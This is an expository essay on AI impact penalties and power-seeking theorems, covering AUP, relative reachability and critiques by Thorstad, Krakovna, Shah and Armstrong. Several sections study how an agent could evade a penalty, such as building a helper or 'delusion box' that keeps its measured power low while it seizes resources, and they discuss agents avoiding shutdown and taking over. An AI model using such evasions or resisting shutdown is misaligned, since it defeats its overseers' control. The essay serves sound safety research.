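Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent can never leave its current state, its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. If it can either stay there or move to one other state and remain there, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With n such states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1). Each extra state therefore adds less power than the one before, from 1/6 for the second to about 0.0001 for the hundredth.

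The theorems about what "most" goals favor are based on counting. Any reward function can be turned into a set of versions by reassigning its rewards to different states in every possible way. An action tends to be optimal if it is the best choice in at least as many of these versions as the alternative is. For example, suppose an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward can either shut down or enter a room with two places where it can stay forever. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the agent does better by staying on. With 999 alternatives to shutdown, it would choose shutdown in one version out of a thousand.

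Turner and colleagues prove more generally that when one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabeled copy of another, most reward functions favor the larger set. They apply this to Pac-Man, where "game over" is a single state the player can't leave, while staying alive leads to thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favor survival, although few resemble the game's real score.

The proofs assume that the world is finite and that the agent can observe all of it and acts optimally. The world also needs the right symmetries, which irregular randomness can break. The count treats every reassignment as equally important, although the paper acknowledges that designers try to pick good reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the results to agents that learn, act imperfectly and see only part of their world. The extended results depend on *retargetability*, meaning that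 the same decision-making procedure can serve many different goals when its settings are changed.

A larger gap between the theorems and catastrophe is that the theorems concern the agent's own options. The paper says that "we do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" seeking power tends to disempower others, and its claim that agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture. Turner argues for it by appealing to competition. Two agents that each want as much coffee as possible have the same goal in one sense, but each wants the coffee for itself. Two agents that each want power compete in the same way once they need the same resources. This is plausible wherever resources are scarce, but nobody in this exchange had proved it.

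The theorems also imply that an optimal agent will tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it closes off options. Leaving the vase whole is therefore a small case of keeping power. The earlier argument for side-effect penalties was that the agent should keep its options, while the argument here is that it should not gain more. AUP's absolute penalty discourages both losing and gaining options.

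### Whose goals, and how much power?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the worry about catastrophe depends on a much stronger claim than the theorems support. Power may help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that agents will sacrifice everything else they value to get it. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent can also seek some power without seeking enough to permanently disempower humanity. He calls the claim that many intelligent agents would go that far *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*.

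In the theorems, an agent has more power when it is better placed to achieve its goals. Thorstad finds it unsurprising that agents would seek power in this sense, and thinks it would be harmless in many cases. The agent might want to be in the best position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Keeping options open also doesn't have to mean taking over. He cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The theorems support the claim that many agents would avoid shutdown. But that mainly answers the objection that people could switch off a dangerous AI, and doesn't explain why the AI would be dangerous.

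Thorstad also objects to the argument's reliance on counting states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there. By this reasoning, designers could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. Thorstad is sympathetic to the objection that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then we can't predict much about what an agent will do from the number of states, and the argument that it will avoid shutdown depends on the same kind of prediction.

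Another problem is that an agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If these numbers were swapped, he would want to rob her, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts creates many more criminal versions of him without making any of them more likely.

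In an earlier version of his argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objected that the theorems assume almost nothing about an AI's designers, when predictions should take into account the choices designers will really make. This seems right as an objection to treating counts of goals that favor power as probabilities. Whether it removes the danger depends on how well training narrows down an AI's goals. Retargetability is a partial reply, because if a procedure could produce many goals and most of them favor power, designers have to get one of the minority that don't. Krakovna and János Kramár have extended the theorems towards trained agents in unfamiliar situations, where training may constrain behavior less. Thorstad expects many of his criticisms to apply to these extensions too.

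He is more optimistic about those choices partly because language models understand moral instructions. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give every living person tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused with sensible reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an AI would do while pursuing a goal over a long task, but it does count against the idea that an AI would take its instructions too literally to see the problem.

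If Thorstad is right, there is less need for a penalty on power. But his objection also raises a problem for the penalty itself. An AI that wants to save whales can do so more easily after learning marine biology or after seizing every fishing fleet. A score based on its ability to achieve goals rises in both cases, but to be useful it has to rise much more when the AI seizes the fleets.

### Turner's later doubts

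Turner came to have a more basic doubt, telling AXRP (2021) that maximizing an objective seemed an unnatural frame for producing the kind of AI people want. He also worried that the approach didn't address *inner alignment*, the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the goal its designers intended, and he expected somebody to adjust the penalty too far.

In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his own post about the theorems. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment." He wrote that the problem was its unrealistic picture of what reward functions do.

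In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it during training, but the system doesn't necessarily come to want reward. Suppose pressing a button would give an AI reward. If training has never reinforced thoughts about getting reward, the AI has no particular reason to seize the button. Turner draws a comparison with drugs. If learners were guaranteed to adopt reward as their goal, a person's own learning process could force them into addiction.

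He put a similar warning on his 2020 posts, and it applies to the penalty as well as the conjecture. The formulas describe an agent that works out how much reward it could collect and plans accordingly. In an ordinarily trained system, a penalty would discourage the habits that led to power gains during training. SafeLife suggests that this can be useful, since the penalty there changed the agent's behavior. That result doesn't depend on assuming that the network wanted a low score. But the penalty doesn't guarantee that the system will have no reason to seek power in a new setting.

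One reply is that some agents do optimize reward, such as those that plan by searching for the plans with the most reward. The revised penalty that Turner proposed in 2020 was for an agent of this kind.

### Making the agent pay for its own success

The proposal was that an AI should do its task without gaining power. A paperclip AI that followed it might make its factory slightly more efficient, but it wouldn't build lots of new factories or copy itself. Turner liked that the agent would only have to consider its own abilities, so designers wouldn't need to decide whether rearranging some unreachable stars counts as a large change. He accepted that the penalty would hold back good agents along with bad ones. For example, designers couldn't ask an AI to secure the whole future, because it would need power to stop other dangerous AIs.

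The existing version of AUP measured power indirectly, through auxiliary rewards. Turner considered a simple auxiliary reward that gives the agent a point whenever it is on. This looks like a good stand-in for power because gathering resources, preventing shutdown and taking over the world all make it easier to stay on, and so would raise the penalty.

But a clever agent could gain power without changing the measurement. It could build a machine that watches what it does and, whenever it starts working towards the auxiliary reward, limits it to the amount it could originally have collected. The agent's attainable auxiliary utility hasn't changed, so it incurs no penalty and can gain as much power as it likes for its real goal. Turner thought random rewards had the same weakness, and that relative reachability probably did too. The agent might find a "delusion box" that keeps its measured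 abilities constant. The earlier case for random goals relied on attainable utilities usually rising and falling together, but this agent is looking for plans in which they don't.

Turner's solution was to use the agent's own task reward as the auxiliary reward. The agent seeks power to get more of that reward, so it can't make itself better at getting the reward without the score noticing. He then made three more changes. He left out immediate reward, because the agent should be able to collect reward without paying for it. He counted only increases, so that the agent could pass up opportunities freely. And he changed the scale:

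penalty = λ × max(V after the action − V after doing nothing, 0) / (V now − Q of doing nothing)

Here V is the highest expected *task* reward the agent could collect from a state. Q of doing nothing is the expected task reward if the agent pauses for one step and then acts optimally. If pausing doesn't reduce the expected task reward, the denominator is zero and Turner's agent does nothing.

Suppose a factory agent can do nothing, make a small improvement or expand hugely. Ignoring discounting and immediate reward, it could go on to earn 90 points after doing nothing, 92 after the improvement and 100 after the expansion. Under the revised formula, the penalty is (2/10)λ = 0.2λ for the improvement and (10/10)λ = λ for the expansion. The old scale would have divided by 90, giving about 0.02λ and 0.11λ. The difference matters more as the agent gets more capable. If the figures were 990, 992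 and 1,000, the old penalty for expanding would be only about 0.01λ, while the new one would still be λ.

The formula still has gaps. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that exempting immediate reward is safe only if grabbing immediate reward is safe. Another reader noticed that the changing denominator might encourage an agent to concentrate its gains in particular steps. If one available action is extremely valuable, the denominator is large, so a less valuable power gain incurs only a small penalty. The agent could also restrict its own future actions, perhaps by building a helper that holds it back, so that its measured ability stays low while the helper pursues the goal.

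Turner called this last problem one of the main ones remaining. He still thought a solution was plausible, because people had often said that some problem doomed AUP, and the problem had usually turned out to be fixable. A critic replied that the same history could support the opposite forecast, because he had kept finding ways to break measures that people said would work.

### Can an agent pursue a goal without getting better at it?

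Krakovna strongly disagreed with using the agent's own reward. She thought random auxiliary rewards have a decent chance of covering outcomes people care about, whereas the agent's reward is usually a poor guide to what people want, which is why the penalty is needed.

Turner answered that the revised version was meant to stop the AI from taking power, so that people could pursue their own goals, rather than to preserve those goals directly. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper on the power theorems, found a gap in this argument. Impact on people is a change in their attainable utility, but the formula restricts the AI's ability to get what it is rewarded for. Restricting that ability protects people's attainable utility only if both depend on how much power the AI has. Shah agreed that actually keeping the AI's power low would probably work, but he doubted that this formula would do it unless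 the penalty was so strong that the AI did nothing.

He also questioned whether the instruction made sense, because carrying out a plan usually involves becoming more able to achieve the goal. An agent that avoided all such steps could only take whatever reward was immediately available. Another reader gave a similar example, in which an agent can either earn one point per step by repeating an action or go without reward for several steps to prepare for something much better. The revised penalty discourages the preparation even if it involves no dangerous resources.

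Turner replied with the example of a factory manager whose boss asks for lots of paperclips this month and threatens to fire the manager for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner also compared making ten paperclips a day with making ten a day while also taking over a conglomerate that could make millions but never does. Both plans produce the same output, but only the second involves a big gain in power.

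Shah thought the example worked because the boss had named the forbidden actions. He asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, buy a second factory, make people work longer hours, or switch to a steel supplier whose steel caused fewer defects. He didn't know which of these counted as increasing capacity. He was even less sure how to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner said these were good questions but still thought there was something to the idea. He later agreed that Shah and others had made good arguments against his equations.

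Another objection concerned agents that predict well. If an AI knows from the start that it will take over the world in ten years, its estimate of its future reward doesn't jump when it carries out the next step. The formula avoids this problem by comparing that step with pausing for one step. But a short pause may hardly delay a takeover, so the raw difference can be tiny. Turner's new denominator enlarges it. Shah objected that this comparison measures power against a prediction that artificially leaves out what the AI knows.

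Krakovna also pointed out that an agent could have no interest in power and still destroy all the green patterns in SafeLife. If nobody could make them again, people who cared about them would have lost what they wanted. Turner agreed that his revised penalty was unsuitable for SafeLife. That world contains no other agents to take power from, and people can affect it only through the agent, so it makes sense to preserve the agent's options there. He was concerned with superintelligent AI, which might avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, because it would know that breaking them would get it into trouble.

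This is a reasonable priority, but the impressive SafeLife results are therefore little evidence about the version meant to prevent catastrophe. Krakovna noted that this version had been tested only in a small off-switch world, and Turner conceded that it hadn't been thoroughly validated.

### A strawberry on a plate

Krakovna proposed a test based on an example Turner often used, in which an AI has to put a strawberry on a plate. The AI can do this without taking over the world, do it while taking over the world, or do nothing. She wanted evidence that some penalty weight would make the AI choose the first option. She suspected that the task reward and the penalty were directly opposed, so that changing the weight would only switch the AI between takeover and inaction.

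Some made-up numbers show how this could happen:

| Plan | Reward | Penalty in a bad case | Penalty in a better case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry, no takeover | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Strawberry and takeover | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent maximizes reward − λ × penalty. In the bad case, the modest plan scores 5 − 5λ, takeover scores 12 − 10λ, and doing nothing scores 0. The modest plan beats doing nothing only if λ is below 1 and beats takeover only if λ is above 1.4, so no λ makes the agent choose it. If a designer starts with a high λ and gradually lowers it, the agent does nothing until λ falls below 1.2 and then takes over the world.

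In the better case, the agent chooses the modest plan whenever λ is between 0.875 and 2.5, because the plan beats takeover above 0.875 and beats doing nothing below 2.5. A designer who lowers λ gradually would see the agent start doing the task just below 2.5 and could stop there, but going straight from 3 to 0.5 would miss the whole range.

A safe range for λ exists only if the penalty grows by a larger factor than the reward between a reasonable plan and a catastrophic one. Takeover has 2.4 times the reward of the modest plan, with only twice the penalty in the bad case and five times the penalty in the better case. Turner hoped catastrophic plans would have at least ten times the penalty of any reasonable plan. He guessed that a reasonable plan could often earn about 20% of the maximum reward. A catastrophic plan could then earn at most five times as much, so a tenfold difference in penalty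 would leave a safe range for λ.

In effect, Krakovna doubts that the agent's own reward can produce such a difference. If each plan's penalty were c times its reward, the agent would score (1 − λc) × reward. It would choose the plan with the most reward when λc is below 1 and do nothing when λc is above 1. The revised penalty isn't exactly proportional to reward, because it leaves out immediate reward and counts unused capacity, as with the idle paperclip conglomerate. For the penalty to work in the strawberry case, taking over the world would have to increase the agent's ability to earn reward far more than it increased the reward the agent went on to collect.

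## The case that measuring harm requires human values

Turner wanted a penalty that would work even if nobody had told the AI what people want. In an earlier list of requirements, which he later stopped endorsing, he argued that an impact penalty is worth having mainly in case the attempt to teach an AI human values fails. A penalty that relied on the same teaching could fail too.

Critics doubt that a penalty can measure harm without drawing on human values. They argue that how bad a change is depends on what people care about, so a score that leaves this out will treat trivial and grave changes alike.

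### A bucket beside a pool

Stuart Armstrong (2019) made this argument in *Reversible changes* with the example of a robot that has to get past a shallow pool. Its fastest route is straight through the water, kicking a bucket at the edge into the pool. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's, which raises the question of whether anyone can undo the kick.

That depends on what they want back. Someone who just needs a bucketful of water can dip the bucket into the pool. Restoring the original balance of salts would take a lot of work, and nobody could recover the same molecules. Armstrong describes the same kick with three possible buckets. One holds ordinary water, another holds water carefully balanced for an industrial process, and the last holds water from the final bath of a much-loved husband who has since died.

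Some made-up numbers illustrate the difficulty for a value-blind score. Suppose AUP uses three auxiliary reward functions, which reward having a full bucket, having a bucketful with the original salts, and having the original water. Kicking over the bucket lowers the agent's attainable utility by 0 for the first, 0.5 for the second and 1 for the third. The average loss is 0.5, whoever owns the water. If the shortcut is worth 0.3 points, the agent takes it when the penalty weight λ is below 0.6 and goes around when λ is above 0.6. Because λ is the same for every bucket, the agent either kicks over the bathwater or walks around a bucket that nobody cares about.

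Armstrong added a note to his post explaining why walking around the bucket doesn't solve the problem, even though it seems a minor inconvenience. Almost everything an agent does is irreversible in some respect, and almost any action would seriously hinder some possible goal. An agent that avoided all such actions would do nothing. Sometimes the robot should kick the bucket, because the water is unimportant and there is something important on the other side of the pool.

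Turner replied that kicking the bucket would affect most goals, so a reasonably farsighted AUP agent would go around it, and he saw no real risk in that. But by this reasoning, the agent would go around all three buckets. Krakovna thought the talk of molecules was a distraction and restated the objection without it. She said that if AUP uses information about human preferences, Turner and Armstrong have nothing to disagree about, but if it doesn't, it may give the same penalty for kicking a more valuable bucket and a less valuable one. Turner and Armstrong both praised her summary, though Turner said their deeper disagreement was about what a penalty needs to do.

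Two other readers tried to tell the buckets apart without using human values. Michael Cohen pointed out that most goals don't depend on particular atoms, so a replacement with the same salts would serve them just as well. The loss is then roughly the cost of making the replacement, so an expensive mixture would get a higher penalty than a cheap one. Donald Hobson looked at the later effects of the kick. If somebody will pour the water into a nuclear reactor that explodes when the salts are slightly wrong, the kick leads to a large physical difference, even though the water looks the same.

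Both ideas work for the industrial water but not for the bathwater, because nobody else would pay for the bathwater and losing it causes no explosion.

Hobson also proposed a rule that the robot shouldn't knowingly affect large amounts of energy. Under this rule, the robot could shuffle an already well-shuffled pack of cards, even if the order later mattered enormously, but it couldn't twitch its elbow in exactly the way that would cause a hurricane. The AXRP interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a similar problem with Krakovna. A butterfly flapping its wings may change all of next year's weather, and that presumably shouldn't count as a side effect, but deliberately sending a hurricane into a major city should. He asked what the difference could be, except that people care about one and not the other.

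Hobson's rule separates the two effects by whether they are predictable, which doesn't require human values. But the rule would also stop an AI from steering a hurricane away from a city, and it doesn't distinguish a storm that hits the city from one that stays at sea.

Armstrong's example is limited because the three situations aren't physically identical. The bereaved owner has memories and will be upset, which an AI with a detailed enough model of the world could predict. But the AI would still need information about what matters to people in order to count the owner's grief as serious damage and a stranger's annoyance at a wet floor as trivial.

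### Objective, safe and useful

Rohin Shah argued more generally that an impact penalty can't easily be objective, safe and useful all at once. He calls a penalty objective if it doesn't depend on human values, safe if it prevents every catastrophic plan, and useful if the AI can still do worthwhile things.

A penalty can easily be objective and safe if it doesn't have to be useful. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 point and earns 0 by doing nothing. A penalty of 2 for doing anything else requires no knowledge of human values and prevents the agent from causing a catastrophe, but only because it makes the agent always do nothing.

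Shah used AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top human players at the board game Go, to show why usefulness is hard to add. In a world where people valued human superiority at games highly enough, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A score that ignores human values would be the same in that world as in ours, so a penalty based on it would either forbid a harmless program in our world or permit a catastrophe in the other.

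Turner answered that a low-impact agent could beat people at Go and still leave them able to win later, for instance by switching the agent off. He didn't think human goals were such that a single defeat would ruin everything, though somebody might care that much about never losing. He asked for a terrible scenario that would get a low score, and said he had yet to see one.

Shah admitted that he hadn't proved his claim, but he thought the argument was strong enough that anyone proposing a penalty should explain why it doesn't apply to theirs. Turner warned against concluding that something can't be done just because nobody yet sees how to do it.

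The AlphaGo example shows that no value-blind score can work for every set of values people might have had. Turner only needs a score that works for the values they actually have, so he can rely on a broad fact about people, such as the fact that losing one game doesn't ruin their future. The agent would compute its penalty without any information about people, but the designers would still be relying on a claim about human values when they trusted it.

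Another participant answered Turner's request with a scenario in which AI makes the world change faster and faster, and people understand less and less of it and come to depend on AI to get anything done, all without a single dramatic event. The participant wanted AI to help people through such a period by negotiating agreements, predicting risks and improving institutions. Those are large effects too, so it isn't clear why the terrible outcome would score higher than the help. Turner replied that limiting how far each agent can push the world would slow the changes down. That would give people more time, but it doesn't explain how a value-blind score could rule out the harm without also ruling out the help.

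Turner also argued that AUP takes some account of human values without having to learn them. People may switch off an agent whose behavior they dislike, and being switched off changes what the agent can achieve. AUP therefore penalizes actions that the agent expects will make people much more likely to switch it off. In the bucket example, this could protect the bathwater, as long as the robot can predict that the owner will find out and switch it off.

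Shah liked this feature but thought that the more AUP relied on it, the less value-blind it would be. It also wouldn't let the AI do everything people wanted. For example, an AI might know that people would want it to stop an approaching asteroid but be unable to because of the penalty.

### Turner's own trade-off

Turner suggested, with low confidence, that designers might have to choose two of three properties for an impact measure:

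- It allows large effects.
- It needs no *ontology*, meaning a set of objects and distinctions that the designers give the agent in advance.
- It makes few or no assumptions about human values.

He thought AUP might achieve small good effects without an ontology or information about values. He could also imagine an agent with an ontology achieving large good effects and avoiding catastrophe, even without many assumptions about what people want.

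Shah doubted that anything could be safe and useful without information about values. Turner's second agent may not be a counterexample, because a suitable ontology can contain much of that information. Anyone who writes an ontology that distinguishes the husband's bathwater from other water has already told the agent something about what people care about.

Another participant in that discussion doubted that designers could avoid relying on human values. The people training a self-driving car might regard a crash as tragic but acceptable, and a deliberate attempt to cover up the crash as unacceptable. The participant saw no consistent way to separate the two without inferring what people value. Turner thought people should be more careful about making this claim. He argued that building an AI that only does small things shouldn't require a full account of human values, even though telling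 an AI not to do anything bad seems to require one.

### Judgments inside the formula

Even a penalty that nobody has taught about human values contains choices that depend on them. David Lindner, Kyle Matoba and Alexander Meulemans examine these choices in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They divide the ideal reward function into one part for the task and another for everything else in the environment. An impact penalty is a rough substitute for the second part. Most of the measures they discuss have the form

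deviation = the sum over goals x of w(x) × f(change in the attainable value of x)

where w(x) is the weight of a goal and f determines how gains and losses count.

The baseline should be safe, and choosing a safe one requires a judgment about what counts as harm. Doing nothing is sometimes dangerous, as it is for an agent driving a car. In those cases designers could ask experts to write a safer default policy, but the experts would have to decide which risks are acceptable.

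The designers also have to decide which of the agent's effects it may undo. It should close a door it opened only as a means to an end, but it shouldn't put a rescued vase back on the belt, because that would defeat the purpose of its task. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal diagram to stop the agent from undoing anything that follows from reaching its goal. This could help, but it would also keep the agent from undoing harmful consequences of success, unless somebody had marked them as harmful.

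The measure of deviation raises a more serious problem. Their example is an AI that runs a chemical plant and loses λ points for each ton of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions each earn 10 points, but one releases 1 ton of poison and the other 5 tons of oxygen. The poisonous reaction nets 10 − λ and the harmless one nets 10 − 5λ. The AI therefore prefers the poisonous reaction for any λ between 0 and 10. If λ is above 10, both reactions lose points and it closes the plant.

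Mass is an unusually crude measure, and a score based on many goals might do better, because poison can kill living things, including people, that some of those goals depend on. But such scores can also penalize good changes. If the plant could capture carbon dioxide at no extra cost, most people would want it to. An absolute penalty would discourage this if it changed what the agent could achieve, even for the better. A decrease-only penalty wouldn't count the gains, but it would still count any options the change closed off. It would also penalize destroying the last samples of a deadly virus, which closes off options but which many people would welcome.

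AUP gives every auxiliary goal the same weight, so it treats keeping a river alive as no more important than keeping one pebble in place. The designer can choose other weights or value functions, but Lindner and colleagues say that how to specify them is still an open problem, and that designers could make the same mistakes with them as with the original reward.

A penalty with weight λ can work like a limit on how much the agent may change the world, so the designer who chooses λ decides how much disruption the task is worth. That might be very little for a cleaning robot and a lot for a robot putting out a fire.

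### Harms that almost any goal would reveal

Turner's main reply is that a penalty doesn't have to judge every bucket case correctly if it prevents catastrophes. He thinks human prospects are robust, so he expects most disasters that ruin them to ruin many other goals too, which would make those disasters detectable without reference to human values.

Turner contrasts people with an imaginary agent that values only universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe. For that agent, one tied shoe is a total catastrophe. If human values were like this, he argues, learning that some particular thing had happened in the distant past could partly ruin the whole universe for us forever, which doesn't seem realistic.

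Another participant, Wei Dai, suggested that people might have at least one brittle goal, which is never to cause extreme suffering, including in computer simulations. Turner answered that people want as little of it as possible, and that one instance wouldn't destroy the value of everything else. He accepted that suffering inside an AI's own computations would be very bad, but considered it a separate problem that impact penalties don't address. Dai also worried that an AI might cause extreme suffering to extort something from people. This might require little change to the physical world, so a penalty wouldn't necessarily prevent it. Turner thought AUP would discourage the extortion, partly because people would want to switch the agent off.

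Suppose a score averages the losses across 1,000 very different goals. An asteroid strike might reduce the prospects of 900 of them to nothing, for a score of 0.9. Spilling the bucket of bathwater might ruin one goal, and spilling the bucket of tap water might ruin a different one, so each would score 0.001. Turner's reply works for the asteroid, which the score easily separates from both buckets, but Armstrong's objection still applies because the score can't separate the buckets from each other.

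The bathwater matters enormously to one person but isn't a catastrophe for humanity. Harms that matter enormously to nearly everyone but barely affect most other goals are harder cases. For example, an AI might scan every painting and historical document in the world and then pulp the originals to save space. People would keep their power and most of their resources, and an agent that wanted to build red cubes would lose almost nothing.

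An even harder case is a drug in the water supply that makes people healthier and more productive but unable to love anyone or get bored by endless repetition. Turner's answer about a traumatized humanity doesn't apply, because the drug would make people better at building red cubes. They might still have the power to reverse the change but no longer want to.

Turner could reply that an AI would have little reason to do either of these things unless it was seeking power. That reply relies on his conjecture about why catastrophes happen and on the robustness of human prospects. The score's usefulness also depends on whose ability to achieve goals it measures, because an AI that takes over the world may become better at almost everything while people lose control.

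### Giving the score some information

Krakovna agrees with much of the critics' case. She told AXRP that a useful measure probably can't ignore human values, but that this may not matter much. In her reply to Armstrong, she said that an impact penalty can use human preferences as long as it needs less information about them than learning human values in general would.

She described two ways to handle the bucket. The first is to change λ. If the robot needs to put out a fire on the other side of the pool, the designer can set a low λ so that the robot kicks the bucket. This works when the task becomes more important, but it doesn't help when the only difference is whose water is in the bucket.

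Krakovna's second method is to give more weight to the states or goals that people care about. This does distinguish the buckets, as the earlier numbers show:

| Water | Goal with all the weight | Score for kicking the bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A full bucket | 0 |
| Industrial | The original salts | 0.5 |
| Last bath | The original water | 1 |

If the shortcut is still worth 0.3 points, any λ above 0.6 now makes the robot kick the ordinary bucket and avoid the other two. If reaching a fire quickly is worth 5 points, a λ of 0.8 also lets it kick over the bathwater in an emergency. But the improvement comes entirely from the weights, and whoever sets them has to know whose bucket it is.

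Krakovna suggested that people might not have to supply the weights themselves, since an AI can infer preferences from the starting state. Shah and colleagues developed a method for this in 2019. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, the method assumes that the world is already optimized to suit people and uses that assumption to learn which parts they care about.

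For example, suppose a robot enters a busy room and finds an intact vase in the middle, where people have walked past it 100 times. If those people were careless and had a 5% chance of breaking it on each trip, it would survive all 100 trips only about 0.6% of the time. If they were careful and had a 0.1% chance, it would survive about 90% of the time. An intact vase is therefore about 150 times as likely if people were careful, which is strong evidence that they care about it. Similarly, a robot might notice that somebody has kept a bucket of old bathwater for months and conclude that it matters to them.

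The starting state is weaker evidence of what people want when it comes to things they never had the power to destroy. Nobody could have removed the oxygen from the atmosphere, so its presence doesn't show that people chose to keep it. A very powerful AI might be the first agent able to destroy such things. It could still learn that people need oxygen by studying how they live, but it would then be relying on much more than the starting state. The starting state can also mislead, because people leave litter they dislike in a river when removing it costs too much.

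Cohen suggested finding a small set of high-level features that would explain what people seem to be trying to achieve, and penalizing irreversible changes in those features. This requires less than a full account of human values, since the AI wouldn't have to know which direction of change people prefer. But it would still have to choose the right features. If it left out love and boredom, the penalty wouldn't cover the harm done by the drug.

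### What remains of the advantage over learning values

Someone who can teach an AI which states and goals matter may not need an impact penalty. One answer in the discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* says that dividing a problem in two helps only if the parts don't depend on each other. Its writer compares a sense of impact to politeness, such as walking down a sidewalk without startling the birds. The writer thinks a solution to alignment would probably include an impact measure, but doesn't expect that solving impact first would make the rest easier.

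Turner raised similar doubts in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, partly conceding Shah's point about usefulness. He wrote that knowing how to measure impact probably wouldn't help anyone teach an AI human values, and that getting useful work out of low-impact agents might be much harder than expected. But *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* suggests that some critics fault impact penalties for not doing something they weren't designed to do. A penalty that limits accidents during testing could be worth having even if it taught the AI nothing about values.

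Armstrong himself thinks a penalty needs only some human preferences, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. Two neighbors may disagree about politics and religion but agree that a robot shouldn't flood either house. If he is right, designers could build these shared preferences into a penalty without first settling the disagreements.

Krakovna was less sure that adding preferences to a penalty would be easier than learning values in general, but she suggested it could be more interpretable. If one part of the reward function deals explicitly with impact, people may be able to examine it and understand why the agent avoided an action. This seems plausible in an example with three weighted goals and a bucket, but she offered no evidence that it would hold for thousands of weights learned by a neural network.

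A penalty also has an advantage when mistakes in the weights do little damage. A disaster that reduced each of the three goals by 0.9 would score 0.9 under any weights that add up to 1. A penalty could therefore still work against it after an attempt to learn human values had failed, which is what Turner wanted a penalty for. But if the designers mistake the bathwater for ordinary water and give all the weight to having a full bucket, the score for spilling it falls from 1 to 0, and the robot kicks the bucket over. Preventing the harm done by the drug would also require good weights, and designers who could supply them would already have taught the AI a large part of what people value.

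## How the description of states changes the score

A designer has to decide what the states are before weighting them. Relative reachability (RR) is an average over all states, so a part of the world that the designer describes with many states can count for more than a part described with two, even if every state gets the same weight.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. A world contains one vase and some people. The vase is either broken or in one of nine positions, and people either control their future or don't, which makes 10 × 2 = 20 states. The agent can move the vase freely between positions. It can also break the vase or end human control, and both are irreversible. In the baseline, the vase is whole, people are in control, and the agent can reach all 20 states.

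With γ at 1, breaking the vase leaves only two states reachable, so the agent loses 18 of the 20 and scores 0.9. If it ends human control, ten states remain reachable because it can still put the vase anywhere or break it, so it scores 0.5. The agent therefore loses less reward for ending human control than for breaking the vase.

Now suppose the designer replaces "people in control" with 99 futures that people might choose, all reachable from the baseline. This gives 10 × 100 = 1,000 states. Breaking the vase leaves 100 of them reachable and still scores 0.9, but ending human control leaves only ten and scores 0.99. The order of the two scores has reversed, although only the description of the world has changed.

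The designer could also have added the detail to the states where people are not in control. With one state for people in control and 99 for the different things the agent might do without them, ending human control removes 10 of the 1,000 states and scores 0.01. An engineering team might well write such a list, since it would know much more about what its machine can build than about what people might choose.

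The description of states also affects the score for ordinary damage. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the agent has broken one of two vases, while in the baseline only the other is broken. RR is 1/4, because one of the four possible states can be reached from the baseline but not from the agent's state. If a state recorded only the number of broken vases, the two situations would be identical and the score would be 0.

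Counting vases in this way would also change how damage adds up. If each of a hundred vases has its own variable, the first one to break accounts for about half of the total score. If a state records only how many are broken, there are 101 states, and each broken vase adds 1/101 to the score. The first vase's large share therefore comes partly from how the states are described, and changing the description removes it without changing the formula.

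### Too much detail and too little

If the description of a state included the position of every air molecule, a robot that carried a cup across the kitchen and back would never return to the state it left, because it would have stirred the air. Breaking a vase stirs the air too. Either action would make practically every exact state that was reachable from the baseline unreachable, so the two actions would get almost the same score. RR would then have the same defect as the unreachability score, which doesn't distinguish between irreversible changes.

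Adding just one variable to the state description, such as the time on the kitchen clock, can also create a penalty for an ordinarily reversible movement. If the robot steps aside at noon and steps back a second later, it can never be in its original place at the time it was standing aside. The movement therefore carries a small penalty, even with γ at 1.

A coarse description has the opposite problem. If a state records only whether the robot has delivered its box, breaking a vase doesn't change the state and adds no penalty. Ending human control could also add no penalty if the description lists only physical objects and their positions, because the buildings, roads and people might all be in the same places afterward.

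Krakovna has pointed out that limits on what an agent can perceive might filter out some irrelevant detail. An agent that can't detect air molecules would treat two states as the same if they differed only in the positions of those molecules, much as people do. But people also fail to perceive some things that matter to them, such as poisonous gas in a room, so designers may not want to limit an agent to human perception.

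### Reaching something similar

Krakovna and colleagues offer a remedy in an appendix. In a large world, the agent may be unable to reach a particular state but able to reach one very much like it. Their *similarity-based reachability* gives partial credit for this, using a distance δ between states. With γ at 1,

R(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of the long-run expected value of e^(−δ), where δ is the distance from the agent's state to y

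If the agent can return to y exactly and stay there, δ is 0 and the reachability is 1. If it can get no closer than 0.1, the reachability is about 0.90, and at a distance of 3 it is about 0.05. Ordinary reachability is the special case in which identical states are at distance 0 and all others are infinitely far apart.

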